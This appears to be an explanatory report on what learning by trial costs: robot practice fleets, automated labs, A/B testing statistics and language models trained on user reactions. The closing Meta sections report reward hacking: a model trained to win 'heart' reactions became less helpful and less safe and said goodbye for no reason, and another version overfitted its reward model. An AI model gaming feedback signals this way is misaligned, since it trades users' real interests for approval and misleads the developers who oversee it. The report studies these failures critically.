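Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured some of these items on a small robot arm they built from 3D-printed parts. The arm practised moving a cube from a table into a tray and back. For each attempt, the software recorded how long it took, how far the joints turned in total (a rough measure of wear) and whether a person had to help.

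A failed trial can take longer than a successful one, even if nothing breaks. In its first unattended session, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded six times. The five failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds it spent on the task, or 56 percent. A success took between 18 and 40 seconds, while a failure could run until the time limit of about 48 seconds.

### A worked example with 96 robots

Estimating the cost in money requires a larger experiment and some assumptions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day when 96 two-armed robots practised together. Their main task was to put a phone, a charger, a cable, a case and a manual into a box and close it. Operators watched for danger, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and reset the scene.

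The robots made 9,834 attempts in about 660 robot-hours, or one every four minutes per robot. The experiment's developers recorded 30 faults, nine of which began in the hardware. The prices in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, as are the robot's lifetime and the number of operators:

| Item | Recorded in the experiment | Assumption | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, including normal wear | 660 robot-hours | A $100,000 robot lasts 10,000 hours | $0.67 |
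| Operators | 660 robot-hours | One operator per four robots, at $30 an hour | $0.50 |
| Repairs | 9 hardware faults | $500 each | $0.46 |
| Materials | 9,834 trials | $0.10 of damaged goods per trial | $0.10 |
| Computing | 48 processors for 6.9 hours | $2 per processor-hour | $0.07 |

The total is $1.80 per trial, or about $17,700 for the day. The first two rows include the cost of resets. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were working on the task, so nearly a third of the robot and operator cost, about $0.38 per trial, covered the time between attempts.

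The result depends heavily on how many robots one person can look after. With an operator for every robot, the total rises to $3.31. If a single robot had destroyed itself, the loss would have added even more, about $10 to the cost of every trial that day.

Practice raised the robots' success rate at packing phones from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. If a badly packed box costs its owner $1, the improvement pays for the day's practice after about 93,000 boxes. At the pace of the experiment, 96 robots could pack that many in about 64 hours. This estimate excludes the cost of the earlier demonstrations and corrections that got the robots to 79.2 percent.

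### From grasping farms to a few hours of practice

Google's early experiments needed far more trials to teach one skill. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. Even at ten cents each, those attempts would have cost more than $80,000. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues used over 580,000 real grasps in *QT-Opt* (2018) to train a network that picked up unfamiliar objects 96 percent of the time.

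Newer robots need less practice because they start with examples from people. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, a person first steers the robot through 20 to 30 successful attempts. The robot then practises while the person watches and takes over when it gets into trouble. Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, took one to two and a half hours of training, but fitting a timing belt around two pulleys took six hours.

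HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead improves a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its method, RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced in *π\*0.6*, works in rounds:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. For some tasks, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
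2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished.
3. The software labels each recorded action as good or bad by comparing what followed with that prediction.
4. The main model trains on all the actions together with their labels. When it next runs, the software asks it for actions of the good kind.

Four robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts per round, without corrections from operators. After two rounds, they folded about 50 percent more items per hour. Box assembly took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human takeovers in each round. Output in boxes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. A factory that had to keep its output above a guaranteed minimum, like the one in a conservative bandit, might have had to stop after the first round.

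In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight tasks at once, including restocking shelves and making tea. Their 16 robots practised for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

| Source and task | Amount of live practice | Human help during practice | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, assembly and other tasks | 1 to 6 hours per task | Takeovers on most tasks, some manual resets | 100 percent success on every task, against an average of 49.7 percent for imitation |
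| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | 600 trials in two rounds | Labels and resets | About 50 percent more items per hour |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 trials in two rounds | Labels, resets and takeovers | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Wang and colleagues, eight tasks | About 60 robot-hours | Takeovers when needed | Average score of 0.95, against 0.76 for imitation |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 660 robot-hours | Labels and resets | Success up from 79.2 to 98.3 percent |

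These figures cover only the last stage of training. Physical Intelligence had already trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Somebody had to pay for that earlier training, though a company that buys or downloads such a model can spread the cost over many tasks.

### How robots avoid resets, and when they can't

A robot can reset its own scene if it learns a second policy that undoes the task. Leave No Trace, an early example from 2018, trains the two policies together and stops an attempt when it predicts that the robot won't be able to return to its starting state. Chaining tasks so that each ends where another can begin also avoids manual resets. Telrandhe and Sharma describe an earlier project that used well-chosen tasks to train a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets.

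Their own arm ran in a loop, with one policy placing the cube in the tray and another retrieving it. At first, the placing policy failed all five attempts in the loop, although it had worked when run alone. Every demonstration had started with the arm in the same position, but in the loop each attempt began wherever the last one ended. Telrandhe and Sharma fixed this by returning the arm to its starting position between attempts, which takes about five seconds.

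Other failures were harder to remove. Late in the first session, the retrieving policy twice stopped a centimetre or two above the cube. The scheduler, which chooses the next task, had no other option and would have kept repeating the 48-second attempt. The arm could also knock the cube out of reach, where neither policy could retrieve it.

Calling a person after two failures in a row did not save time when Telrandhe and Sharma compared this rule with unlimited retries over 51 minutes of robot time. The arm lost 36 percent of its working time to failures with the limit and 27 percent without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. In these sessions, a failure didn't make the next attempt more likely to fail. Placements that followed a failure succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate.

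They propose giving every option a price instead. Each attempt would earn

success − λₜ × seconds − λ_d × joint travel − λₕ × calls for help,

where success is 1 or 0 and each λ is a price that the operator sets in advance. Suppose a second costs 0.005, a call for help costs 0.5 and joint travel is free. A 48-second retry with a 62 percent chance of success is worth 0.62 − 0.24 = 0.38. If a person resets the cube first, the next attempt might take 30 seconds and succeed 80 percent of the time, which is worth 0.80 − 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.15. The robot should retry. If the chance of success without help falls to 10 percent, a retry is worth −0.14, and the robot should call somebody.

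Telrandhe and Sharma tested a pricing rule of this kind by replaying their logs. Its choices were sensible, but they had not yet run it on the robot arm. For a robot that is still learning, they would replace success in the rule with improvement in the robot's skill.

Some projects choose tasks that are easy to undo. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) trains a robot on a hard task partly by reversing recordings of an easier, opposite one. The easier task also resets the scene. In tests with a disk, a computer mouse, a test tube and a brush, the reset worked in 84.4 percent of cycles on average, so a person still had to step in about once every six cycles. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot to insert memory cards, they did not lock each card in place, which made the cards easier to remove.

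Another way to reset a trial is with a program. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents use scripted movements to put the objects back. They can start the next trial just before the hardest step, such as inserting a pin, so the robot spends less time on parts it already does well. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mentions a project in which a second robot resets the scene and protects a humanoid while it learns.

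None of these methods can reverse a task that permanently changes its materials. Wang and colleagues' robots sliced fruit for juice, a task that requires someone to supply new fruit for each trial. A broken cup also has to be replaced, and a robot is most likely to break things while it is learning.

### Keeping trials close to what people have shown

A robot arm that moved at random would damage many objects before it found a useful action. HIL-SERL avoids this partly by drawing half of each training batch from human demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. The demonstrations give the robot examples of success from the start, so it doesn't have to discover the whole task by chance.

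The operator then corrects mistakes with a SpaceMouse, which moves the arm in three dimensions. Corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because the learner can attribute these successes to the situations that came before them and so overestimate how well it is doing. In one task, the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so Luo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations instead of corrections.

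This approach is still common. The robots in *ReF-HIL* (2026) also started with 20 successful demonstrations per task and learned from an operator's corrections.

A limit on force protects against damage when the operator is too slow to intervene. Luo and colleagues used a controller that makes the arm push like a spring towards a target position. The policy chooses the target, but the controller limits how far it can be from the hand. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most one centimetre away, the arm can't push steadily with more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, whatever the policy chooses. Engineers set this limit before training starts, whereas SafeOpt enlarges its safe set as it learns. Luo and colleagues' robot assembled parts of a computer, which then started up.

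A force limit doesn't stop a robot from spilling coffee or dropping a phone. Developers can reduce such accidents by keeping the new policy close to the old one. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence method that freezes the large model and trains a small network to adjust the large model's suggested movements. Training rewards the small network for success and penalizes it for moving away from those suggestions. The paper calls this local refinement. On one difficult screw-insertion task, the method raised the success rate from 20 to 65 percent.

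Because of this caution, the robot rarely tries anything very different. Amin and colleagues describe exploration in RECAP as "largely greedy". The robot does what its current policy rates best, and new behaviour comes from small random variations or from a person taking over. They consider this reasonable when the original policy is already fairly good. But if the demonstrations all use a poor method, small variations may never lead to a better one.

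Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their learning method doesn't explicitly model safety. These systems therefore usually rely on safeguards outside the learning method, mainly a cautious starting policy and a person who can intervene.

### What robots learned beyond the demonstrations

Robots that practice can still do much better than robots that only imitate people. Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with policies trained only to imitate people, using the same amount of human data. Imitation succeeded in 49.7 percent of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds, while HIL-SERL succeeded every time and took 5.4 seconds. The largest gap was on the timing belt, where imitation succeeded only 2 percent of the time.

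These comparisons don't separate the effect of the robot's own trials from the effect of using human corrections better. Amin and colleagues came closer with a test in which they laid out a T-shirt so that the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or extra demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The robot supplied all the new actions, though people still judged the results.

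On the four longest tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy that imitated demonstrations scored 0.68. Offline reinforcement learning on existing records, which included failures and free play, raised the score to 0.79. Live practice, which included some human takeovers, raised it to 0.91. About half of the gain therefore came from better use of old data and needed no new trials.

More practice doesn't always help, because a small fleet may not collect enough useful successes. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* takes the last few seconds before a failure, searches the fleet's records for successful attempts that passed through a similar situation, and trains more heavily on what those robots did next. With 8 robots, phone packing got worse after practice. With 16 robots the success rate reached 86.7 percent, and with 96 it reached 98.3 percent. Each robot practised for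 the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data.

The 96-robot policy did better than six people who packed the box by remote control and succeeded in 75 percent of attempts. Xu and colleagues also report that their robot was faster than an expert operator on one delicate part of a task. Remote control is awkward, though, so a person using their own hands would be harder to beat.

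*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a robot has improved on its demonstrations only if the gains persist in independent tests and under physical disturbances. It also says studies should report the number of physical trials, human interventions and safety incidents. The phone-packing policy meets part of this standard because its developers tested it 120 times on two robots that had not been used to collect training data.

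Most of this evidence concerns speed and reliability. A robot that inserts a memory card twice as fast has learned something its demonstrators didn't show it, but we can't tell from success rates and times whether it found a new method. The experiments are much better evidence that cautious practice can perfect a known method than that it can find a new one.

### Experiments that use up their materials

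Laboratories rely more directly on finding something unknown. They usually don't have to undo a trial, because a robot can mix the next sample in a clean container. The main costs are the chemicals, the equipment and the measurements needed to identify what the experiment made.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2023, used robots to mix powders, heat them in furnaces and analyse the results with X-rays. Software chose the recipes and revised them after failures. Over 17 days, the laboratory tried 355 recipes for 58 target compounds. Its developers originally claimed to have made 41 of the compounds, or about one for every nine recipes tried.

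Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists disputed the claim in 2024. They argued that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They said many of the products were known compounds, in which some atoms were mixed at random rather than arranged in the regular order that had been predicted. A laboratory can lower the cost of each trial and still learn little if it can't measure the result properly.

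Results are easier to check when the aim is to make more of a known substance. In work announced in 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, and the laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The companies reported cutting the cost of producing the protein by 40 percent.

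That figure is the saving on each gram of protein, so it doesn't include the cost of the 36,000 trials. Whether the search was worthwhile depends on how much protein people make with the new recipe. The experiment used only one protein, and a mixture that works well for it may not work as well for others. But a bad mixture wasted only a tiny amount of material and didn't harm the next sample, so the model could try thousands of unfamiliar combinations. A robot arm working beside a person has far less freedom to experiment.

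## What commercial experiments on users yield and cost

Online companies also run thousands of trials, but theirs involve people. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. Most of them test a change that an employee expected to be an improvement, so the results are the best available record of how often a plausible change to a live product helps. Companies test chatbots in the same way, usually without asking each user for permission.

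### How often a plausible change helps

Most changes don't help. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected these success rates:

| Company | Date of source | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2009 | 33 percent | A statistically significant gain on the measure the team wanted to improve |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 2014 | 15 percent | A gain on the main measure that the company believed was real |
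| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 2007 to 2020 | 10 percent | The same, by each company's own way of counting |
| Airbnb search | 2022 | 8 percent | The same, with a stricter threshold and repeats of borderline tests |

The different ways of counting make the success rates hard to compare, and Kohavi and colleagues offer them only as ballpark figures. Kohavi and Chen wrote in 2024 that rates of 10 to 20 percent were the most common. They also distinguish ideas from experiments. A team whose first attempt fails may revise it and test again, so a larger share of ideas may eventually succeed than the rate per test suggests.

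Dmitriev (2016) reported in slides that a third of Microsoft's ideas made things significantly better, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. The employees who proposed the harmful ideas had expected them to help too.

### Why small improvements need millions of users

The gains from successful changes are usually small. Kohavi and his co-authors (2026) write that, in their experience, a change typically moves its measure by less than 1 percent and rarely by more than 2 or 3 percent. In one of their examples, Airbnb's search team ran 250 tests over 18 months and raised the share of visitors who book by 6 percent in total. The average successful test added 0.3 percent, so about 20 of the 250 would account for the whole gain.

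A small gain is hard to tell from chance. Suppose each version has n users, and σ is the standard deviation of the measure, which describes how much it varies between users. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. This puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of crossing it, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which practitioners round up to

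n ≈ 16σ²/δ² users in each version.

Suppose 5 percent of a shop's visitors buy something, so the variance σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A relative gain of 1 percent would raise the rate to 5.05 percent, a difference δ of 0.0005. To detect that gain, the shop needs about 3 million visitors in each version. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many.

Twenty tries were enough for the coding assistant earlier because the two possible success rates, 40 and 90 percent, were far apart. If a new fix worked 70.7 percent of the time and the old one worked 70 percent of the time, a test would need about 69,000 repairs with each fix to detect the difference.

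A large company can afford this kind of experiment more easily than a small one. If the change lowers the purchase rate by 1 percent, the shop loses about 1,500 sales among the 3 million visitors who get it. A company with 300 million visitors a year would gain 150,000 sales a year from a change that raised the rate by 1 percent, so one success would make up for about a hundred such failures. A shop with 3 million visitors a year would need two years to complete the test, and a success would bring it only 1,500 more sales a year.

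Small tests can also produce very large errors. In 2023, the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a study in which rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised the click-through rate by 55 percent in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues tested rounded buttons on the websites of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian shops, with more than 1.9 million users in each test. The estimated gains were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, and none was statistically significant. The tests ran for 6 weeks at SeaWorld and 16 at the shops.

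### Winners that are only luck

Even a test of the right size can mislead when real improvements are rare. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements and 900 have no effect. With an 80 percent chance of detecting each improvement, it finds 80. By chance, 2.5 percent of the ideas with no effect, or about 22, also look significantly better. About 22 percent of the company's 102 apparent winners are therefore false. Kohavi and colleagues call this share the false positive risk, and others call it the false discovery rate.

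By the same calculation, the risk is 6 percent at Microsoft's success rate and 26 percent at Airbnb search's. If the tests are so small that they detect only 20 percent of real improvements, a company where one idea in ten works will find 20 real improvements and 22 false ones for every 1,000 ideas it tests.

*False Positive Risk in A/B Testing*, an article from Analytics Toolkit, a company that sells testing software, claims that the equation behind these figures doesn't work. The example also assumes that every failed idea has no effect. Many ideas do harm, and harmful changes seldom pass as improvements, so the true share of false winners may be lower. A company also has to infer its real success rate from the same noisy tests.

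If the company repeated the tests on the 102 winners, on average 64 of the 80 real improvements would pass again, along with fewer than one of the 22 useless changes. But the company would use more traffic and lose 16 improvements it had already found.

Checking a test every day and stopping as soon as the result looks good adds more false winners, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to look like a gain. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compares several rules for stopping early. One rule was to declare success as soon as a 90 percent uncertainty interval looked good enough. It led to 78 recommended launches, 50 of which would have shown no clear effect if the tests had run to the end. Another rule was to declare success when the estimated chance of a successful final result rose above 90 percent, and to abandon the test when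 it fell below 10 percent. This stricter rule led to 26 recommended launches, of which 8 had no clear effect, but it also found fewer genuine gains, 18 against at most 28.

### When a few ideas bring most of the gain

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, found that Bing might do better with more and smaller tests, although the sample-size rule suggests running large ones. They analysed 1,466 of Bing's tests, which averaged about 19 million users and lasted 11 days on average.

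The main measure was how often a search session succeeded. The average change had almost no effect on it, and releasing every idea would have made Bing slightly worse. But the largest measured gain was 1.5 percent, 24 times the standard deviation of all the results. If the results followed a bell curve, nobody would ever see such an outlier. Statisticians call distributions that produce such outliers fat-tailed.

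In the tail, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is roughly proportional to x^−α. If α is 3, an effect twice as large is eight times as rare. The estimate of α for session success was 1.15, which makes it only about 2.2 times as rare. At that value, a few very good ideas bring most of the total gain. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article that quotes a version of the research, reports that the top 2 percent of ideas account for 74.8 percent of the gains.

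A company can detect a huge success with fewer than 20 million users. Azevedo and colleagues proved that when α is below 3, the first few users in a test are the most valuable. When α is above 3, a very small test is nearly worthless because its result is too noisy to change a decision. They estimated that a Bing test with 1 million users would have about 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. If Bing had 20 equally promising ideas, testing each on 1 million users would therefore be worth about 15 times as much as testing one idea on all 20 million.

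The researchers also considered a smaller change, since Bing may run out of good ideas before it runs out of users to test them on. If Bing tested 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users, its gains would rise by about 18 percent. In one part of Bing, about 20 percent of finished ideas failed a preliminary review and never reached users. That review seemed to predict the results of live tests poorly, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the ones that passed.

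*Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes how Bing nearly missed a major success. In 2012, an employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. The work would take only a few days, but managers gave it a low priority, and it waited for months. When an engineer finally tested it, Bing's revenue rose by 12 percent.

The case for small tests has limits. Small tests exaggerate the gains from winning ideas, which have usually benefited from some luck. Bing should therefore require a larger measured gain from a small test before releasing a change. Two measures of long-term use also had thinner tails, with α close to 4, so tests of long-term effects should stay large. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to every product, although a 2019 overview by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of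 Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, also mentions fat tails at Facebook and eBay. The published version of the Bing study, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), keeps the main conclusion.

The model also leaves out users' losses during a test, because a successful change brings far larger gains after its release. This is reasonable for a search engine, where the worst result on any of the measures was a 13 percent drop and Bing could end the test. A hospital couldn't use this argument to justify dropping its preliminary review of treatments.

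### Whether companies that test grow faster

A company can run good tests and still gain little if it has few ideas or ignores the results. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, looked for an effect of A/B testing on whole companies. They combined weekly web traffic for 35,000 startups between 2015 and 2018 with records of when each installed A/B testing software. At the start, 7.6 percent of the startups used it, and 16.75 percent adopted it over time.

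Among startups, adopting testing was associated with an 11 percent rise in page views and a 9 to 18 percent higher rate of new product introductions. Startups that tested also had more extreme outcomes, with more weeks over 100,000 page views and more weeks with none, and the younger ones failed sooner. Koning and colleagues suggest that founders who test learn earlier whether their ideas are good.

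The later journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports that performance improved by 30 to 100 percent after a year of use. The two versions may measure performance differently, but such a wide range makes it hard to say how much testing helps.

The startups chose whether to use the software rather than being assigned to it at random. Comparing each company with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as the founders' schooling, but not the effect of other changes around the time of adoption. For example, a startup that has just raised money may hire a product manager, who buys testing software and also improves the product in other ways. Page views would then rise after adoption even if the tests contributed nothing.

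### Limiting the damage from a release

A company can reduce the harm from a bad change by controlling how the change reaches users. Engineers use the same methods for production software, where the main worry is often an outage rather than a lost sale.

Shadow testing lets engineers try a new version of a system before any user depends on it. The new version receives a copy of each real request, but users get only the old version's responses. By comparing the two versions, engineers can find crashes, slow responses and wrong calculations, but they can't learn how users would have reacted to the new responses. To avoid charging anyone's card twice, they also have to connect the new version to an imitation of the payment provider, so the test can miss problems that would occur only with the real one.

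In a staged release, the company gives the new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and checks the results at each stage. Automatic rollback restores the old version if errors exceed a limit engineers set in advance.

Suppose a shop handles 100,000 payments an hour, of which 2 percent normally fail, and a faulty update raises this to 12 percent. If 1 percent of customers get the update, about 120 of their payments will fail in the first hour instead of the usual 20. An automatic rule can easily detect this and restore the old version after about 100 extra failures. If every customer had received the update, it would have caused about 10,000 extra failures in that hour.

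A small first stage limits the harm from large faults but makes small ones slow to find. If the update raises the failure rate only from 2 to 2.1 percent, detecting the rise reliably at the 1 percent stage takes about 157,000 payments, or six and a half days. (This is half of what the sample-size rule gives, because the old version's group is so large that it adds almost no noise.) A shop that moves to the next stage after a day will probably miss the fault, which will then cause 100 extra failures an hour once everyone has the update.

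Engineers want to check a release continuously, but repeated checks produce more false alarms. Sequential tests adjust the threshold to limit these false alarms. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines such tests with a staged release, and its developers put the method into production.

Restoring old code doesn't restore a table that the new code has deleted. Engineers can keep the old table and write to both it and the new one until they trust the new version, but they have to plan this before the release.

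A staged release can also miss a coding assistant's rare failures, because each repair it makes is different. Suppose a new version deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 repairs. A first stage of 1,000 repairs has a 99 percent chance of finishing without a deletion, and the company would then give the assistant to everyone. Even in the first stage, the assistant could do serious harm to a customer, because a staged release limits only how many customers it reaches.

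### Traffic spent on exploration

In most A/B tests, people choose the alternatives, but recommendation systems can also explore by themselves. *PIE* (2023) describes a four-week test that Facebook ran on its video service, Facebook Watch. The system showed some users videos outside their known interests and used their reactions to improve later recommendations.

The researchers counted strong connections between viewers and video creators. Exploration increased the number of these connections by 3.5 percent, and the number with new creators by 0.85 percent. The researchers used other groups of users to measure two parts of the effect separately. One was showing people unfamiliar videos without learning from their reactions. The other was using what the system had learned to recommend videos to people who hadn't taken part in the exploration. One of these parts had no clear effect, and the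 other added only 0.55 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have required both together, with the system learning from the same people it was exploring with.

Ordinary A/B tests can understate the benefits of exploration. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They note that A/B tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or even a drop. Both groups in such a test share the same videos, so if exploration in one group reveals that a new video is good, the system can recommend it to the other group too. The difference between the groups then leaves out much of the benefit. Su and colleagues therefore measured how exploration enlarged the stock of videos that the system could usefully recommend, and then how a larger stock affected users over time.

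Both platforms could explore freely because a poor recommendation wastes only a few seconds of a user's time. Their results are good evidence that the benefits of exploration can outweigh the losses when failures do so little harm.

### Ideas nobody tested and harm nobody measured

Success rates describe only the changes that companies were willing to test. Employees never propose some ideas, and managers reject others as too strange or risky. Azevedo and colleagues had no complete record of the ideas that Bing developed but never tested, so their suggestion that the rejected ideas are as good as the tested ones rests on a preliminary look at one part of the company. If bold ideas fail more often but occasionally produce larger gains, the published success rates are too high for them and the published gains are too small.

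The most harmful tests can also be missing from the data. Azevedo and colleagues left out tests that lasted less than a week, since Bing may have aborted them. This was sensible for their purpose, because a few days of data are unreliable. But a company is most likely to abort a test when the change is doing obvious damage, so the remaining tests may make experimenting look safer than it was.

They also left out tests longer than four weeks, which were rare. A change that adds advertisements can raise revenue for a month but drive users away over the following year, and it would look like a success in an 11-day test. Bing tracks measures of long-term use, but they are much noisier. One had an average standard error of 0.158 percent, compared with 0.029 percent for session success, so detecting the same percentage change in the long-term measure would take about 30 times as many users.

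Comparing users won't reveal harm to people outside the test, such as a seller whose products a new ranking hides. Harm to users is also hard to find when it is rare. If a change seriously injures one user in 10 million, a test that gives the change to 3 million users has a 74 percent chance of containing no injury.

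## Language models trained on the behaviour of their users

Some companies train language models on users' reactions, so the suggestions people accept and the answers they praise change the model's weights. An A/B test uses such reactions only to choose between finished versions of a product. Most of the evidence on live training comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. Outsiders can't check the reported gains because the usage data are private.

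### Two systems at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge amount of feedback on its suggestions at almost no cost.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

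0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25 percent, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

During training, the model chooses partly at random, and choices that earned more reward become more likely. Each update is only correct if it is computed from data generated by the current checkpoint. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can compute the next update, and each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues mention no tests before each release, but a poor suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment.

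The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 for the same amount of work, accept about 30 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. Almost the whole gain would therefore come from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes cost more. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

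1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, and release it if it does not do significantly worse than the old one.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but the rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, so the model can learn whether someone kept the edit that afternoon, but not whether the edit caused a fault a month later.

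In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, so the precision of these figures is unclear. Cursor says it still releases an improved checkpoint several times a day.

### Two systems at Meta

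Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, but do so on only about 0.1 percent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these hearts.

Cursor updated its model directly from user reactions, whereas Meta first used a million logged examples to train a reward model that predicts whether a response will get a heart. Meta then trained a language model with 70 billion weights to score well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best one. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model. Each training run took one to two days on 256 processors.

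The reward model had looked reliable. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But nobody had trained those versions to raise that score. The researchers next trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
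|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | None | 0.72 percent |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7 percent | −4 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28 percent | −16 percent | 2.8 percent |

A 28 percent rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The gain for the moderate version is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent. The helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' statement that the method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Safety also got somewhat worse in both trained versions.

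The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The aggressive version also said goodbye for no reason, sometimes several messages in a row, to a user who was typing gibberish. The model had learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation because people often leave a heart there. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Meta's second system runs the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the system's language model, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta typically tested each of these eight for a week by giving it to 10 percent of traffic and comparing the results with those from another 10 percent on the current version.

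The tests mainly measured breadth, the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and depth, the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. A week of such data can show that people talk to a character more, but not whether talking more benefits them.

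Users' reactions had a smaller role in this training than in Meta's work on hearts. Paid annotators compared responses to prompts, many of them from real conversations, and their choices trained the main reward model. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only helped select training examples. Nie and colleagues kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning because they found them too easy to exploit.

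The annotators' choices did not prevent failure either. Version 12 seemed much better than the previous version on prompts from users, where a reward model preferred its responses 70.7 percent of the time, but on internal prompts the model preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The researchers concluded that the version had overfitted, meaning that it had learned quirks of the reward model that didn't matter to people. They now try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 percent, and ideally around 60.

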